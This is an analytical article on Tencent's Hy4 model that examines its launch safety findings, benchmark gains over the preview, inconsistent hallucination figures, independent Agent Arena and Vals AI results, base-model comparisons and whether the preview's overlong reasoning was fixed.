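Tencent's own experts reviewed records of Hy4's work in biology. They found that it had good basic knowledge but a limited ability to turn that knowledge into workable experiments. Hy4 was clearly behind the leading models at designing open-ended experiments. Tencent had not found that the model made biological or chemical harm significantly easier.

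The company's specialists saw no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking or of bypassing protections, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story.

The launch reports include no scores from the tests behind these findings, so it is hard to judge how strong the findings are. The biological finding also may not last, because it depends on Hy4 being bad at practical experiment design, and Tencent is training its models to do more scientific research.

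Readers of the system card should check which files the testers used. A developer can download the base model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune the instruct model until it stops refusing them. Tests of the ordinary instruct model alone would provide little evidence of how the base model or a fine-tuned version behaves.

### Gains in Tencent's announcement

The next table collects the results that compare the two versions. The last two rows come from outside testers.

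| Test | Hy4 preview | Hy4 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Research Agent Benchmark (iRaB) | – | – | up 12.03 percentage points |
| GameDev | – | – | up 19.1% |
| GameLogic | – | – | up 9.8% |
| Hallucination rate, English release | 12.95% | 7.2% | down 5.75 points |
| Hallucination rate, Chinese report | 15.76% | 5.45% | down 10.31 points |
| Errors from unsupported assumptions | 23.1% | 5.6% | down 17.5 points |
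| Agent Arena, net improvement | +1.1% | +5.4% | up 4.3 points |
| Vals AI, terminal tasks | 8.08% | 39.39% | up 31.31 points |

The financial AI company Rabyte ran iRaB, its internal benchmark. An outside tester makes the result somewhat more credible than one of Tencent's own, but the announcement doesn't include either version's score. A 12-point gain could be a rise from 30% to 42%, which would leave a model that fails most tasks, or from 80% to 92%, which would remove more than half of its failures.

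The gains on the game benchmarks are even harder to interpret because Tencent reports them in "percent", which could mean relative increases or percentage points. If the preview had scored 40 on GameDev, a relative increase of 19.1% would bring Hy4 to 47.6, while an increase of 19.1 percentage points would bring it to 59.1. Dotson noted that the baseline scores are internal and unreleased. Tencent also didn't say in the announcement how many tasks there were or how it scored them.

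Tencent's two blind tests don't show whether Hy4 improved after the preview, because they used different tasks and raters. In August, 163 of Tencent's own experts rated the preview's work on 203 engineering tasks and gave it an average of 2.99 out of 4. In November, 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, rated Hy4 at 3.04 on 579 financial tasks. GLM-5.3 took part in both tests, and its score fell from 2.92 to 2.68, so the tasks and raters evidently affect scores far more than the 0.05 points between the two Hy4 results.

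Tencent's claims are more modest when it compares Hy4 with other companies' models. 陈骏达 reports that Hy4 beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on several public benchmarks for programming, search and office work, but trailed GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In its blog, Tencent describes the gap to the best closed models as large, especially on its hardest internal tests of mathematics, long programming projects, model development and questions about images.

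### Two sets of hallucination rates

Tencent's English release says that Hy4's hallucination rate fell from 12.95% to 7.2% in "internal evaluations". 凤凰网 reported on the same day that it fell from 15.76% to 5.45% in a search test that Tencent built. Both say that errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%, so the two sets of figures apparently come from the same group of evaluations.

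The two sets of hallucination rates can't be the same results rounded differently. A simple difference in counting, such as dividing the same errors by the number of answers in one set and the number of questions in the other, is also unlikely. That would normally shift both rates in the same direction, but the Chinese figure is higher for the preview and lower for Hy4.

The two pairs of rates are more likely to come from different sets of questions, or from two runs of one test with changes in between. The English release gives its rates right after describing improvements to search, so its test probably involved search too. Tencent has not explained the difference. When citing the improvement, it is safer to give both pairs, which correspond to reductions of 44% and 65%.

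The preview's 23.1% rate of unsupported assumptions is higher than either of its hallucination rates. That would be impossible if unsupported assumptions counted as hallucinations and all the rates covered the same answers, so the 23.1% must have a different basis. It may be the share of all mistakes that came from guessing, or it may come from a separate test.

A low rate on a search test is also compatible with the 89% rate of answering without knowing that Artificial Analysis measured. Artificial Analysis tested what the model knows without looking anything up, and a model can report search results faithfully but still guess when it has none.

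One small observation from 陈骏达's test supports Tencent's claim. While Hy4 was making a slide presentation about SpaceX's quarterly results, a regional block stopped it from downloading one of the documents. Hy4 searched for other sources instead of inventing the document's contents, and mentioned the problem in its answer. The few figures that 陈骏达 checked were correct.

### Independent comparisons

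Agent Arena provides the broadest outside comparison of the two versions. Its users give AI agents long tasks of their own, and it scores the models on task success, user satisfaction, following instructions and reliable use of tools. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一* (2026), the preview had a net improvement score of +1.1% and ranked 25th. The final version entered in 14th place with +4.7%, then rose to 13th with +5.4%. The latest score is based on more than 12,000 sessions.

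Hy4's score changed by 0.7 points between two updates, although the model was presumably the same, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Its lead over the preview is 3.6 points using the first score and 4.3 using the second, so the improvement is probably real. However, the comparison was not controlled, since users chose the tasks and could have given each model different ones.

The separate scores published with the first result show where Hy4 is strong and weak:

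- Confirmed success, based on users saying that the task worked: +8.7%, 11th place.
- Steerability, or how well the model changes course after a correction: +5.7%, 14th.
- Praise compared with complaints: +3.8%, 18th.
- Reliability of command-line work: +6.2%, 20th. The preview was 41st.

The jump in command-line reliability agrees with Vals AI's terminal test, where Hy4 had nearly five times as many successes as the preview, according to Radar Digital. The two testers used different methods, and both found a large gain. Neither comparison covers long documents or mathematics, where the evidence for an improvement over the preview still comes from Tencent.

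### What the base models show

Tencent's card for Hy4-base compares it with Hy3 preview Base, the base model from April. Hy4-base scores higher on all 18 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but lower on MBPP-plus, a set of short programming problems. The table shows some of the results in per cent, all measured by Tencent. The table includes Hy4 flash to help separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

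| Test | Hy3 preview | Hy4 flash | Hy4 | Hy4's gain over Hy3 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 26.4 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 30.8 |
| Chinese-SimpleQA | 69.6 | 74.6 | 83.9 | 14.3 |
| U-MATH (university mathematics) | 60.9 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 10.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 52.3 | 57.8 | 62.7 | 10.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple choice) | 65.8 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 8.1 |
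| C³ (Chinese reading comprehension) | 75.9 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 6.5 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 54.6 | 54.7 | 57.6 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 1.3 |

The gains average 8.6 points on the ten knowledge tests but only 2.5 on the six reasoning tests. This is partly because some tests left little room for improvement, such as ARC-Challenge, where the preview already scored 96%.

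Hy4 flash is smaller than Hy3 preview, so its higher scores must come from something other than size. On U-MATH, it improves on Hy3 preview by 8.9 points, compared with 10.7 for Hy4, which suggests better training data or methods. On SimpleQA, it improves by only 11.1 points, compared with 30.8 for Hy4, so most of Hy4's gain there probably required the larger model. The comparison is imperfect because Hy4 flash has a different design, including its Engram component.

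These results don't show what changed between August and November, because Tencent released no base model for the Hy4 preview. The table instead compares Hy3 preview with the final Hy4, which has 2.6 times as many parameters, a new attention design, the Hy4 preview's pre-training and whatever Tencent added later. The Hy4 preview may already have achieved nearly all of the gains in the table.

The two instruct models allow a more direct comparison because anyone can download both. The preview scores 92.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, which leaves little room to measure progress. A harder test would be more informative if both models ran with the same prompts, tools and reasoning setting. It would measure the combined effect of pre-training and post-training but could not separate them.

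### Did Tencent fix the preview's faults?

Tencent admitted that the preview spent too long reasoning about complex tasks and checked its own work too often. 骁云, whose test for 光子星球 is the source of the *Three-Body* result, also reported long delays while the preview was thinking, along with some instability, and hoped that the final version would be more stable.

陈骏达, who had early access, reported that Hy4 took one or two minutes to make small changes to a web page and that its reasoning looked more concise than the preview's. This is the best evidence of an improvement in Hy4 itself, but it is one user's impression from easy tasks, while Tencent's admission was about complex ones. The article has no token counts and no times for the preview on the same requests. APPSO found Hy4 clearly better than the preview on real work in general, but a model can do better work and still reason for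 too long.

A typical Agent Arena task cost $0.57 with Hy4 and about $1.47 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at its "Max" setting. These two models have different prices per token, so the gap doesn't show which one generates more tokens. Hy4 and its preview have the same prices, so their costs per task would be a good indicator of token use, but 凤凰网's report gives no cost for the preview.

陈骏达's longest test suggests that Hy4's review of its own work may have problems besides excessive checking. The task was to turn a flat picture of Tencent's penguin mascot into a 3D model with space for a screen in its belly. Hy4 finished a first version in 17 minutes, then made six rounds of corrections in a little over half an hour. It checked the geometry well but repeatedly drew the left eye as a black curve instead of a white oval. It got the eye right only after enlarging the reference picture four and eight times.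 The preview could not have processed the picture, so the error is a weakness in a new ability, and fewer checks would not have helped.

In the same test, Hy4 kept to the original goal even though the task used about 500,000 tokens of context. 陈骏达 saw each version improve on the last without damaging parts that were already right.

A tester could easily check whether the faults are gone by giving both versions the same 50 complex tasks on the same host, with reasoning set to "high" and drafting switched off. The test would record reasoning tokens, time and success rate. The tasks can't include images, because the preview can't read them. To measure excessive checking, the tester could record how often the model repeats a test that has already passed when nothing has changed since. Shorter reasoning is an improvement only if the success rate doesn't fall.

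The Hy team, including Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, answered questions on Reddit the day after the weights came out. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that the team said Hy4 still had significant room for improvement, especially in post-training, and that the team was investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning. Post-training largely determines how long a model reasons and how often it checks itself, so some of the preview's habits may remain in Hy4.
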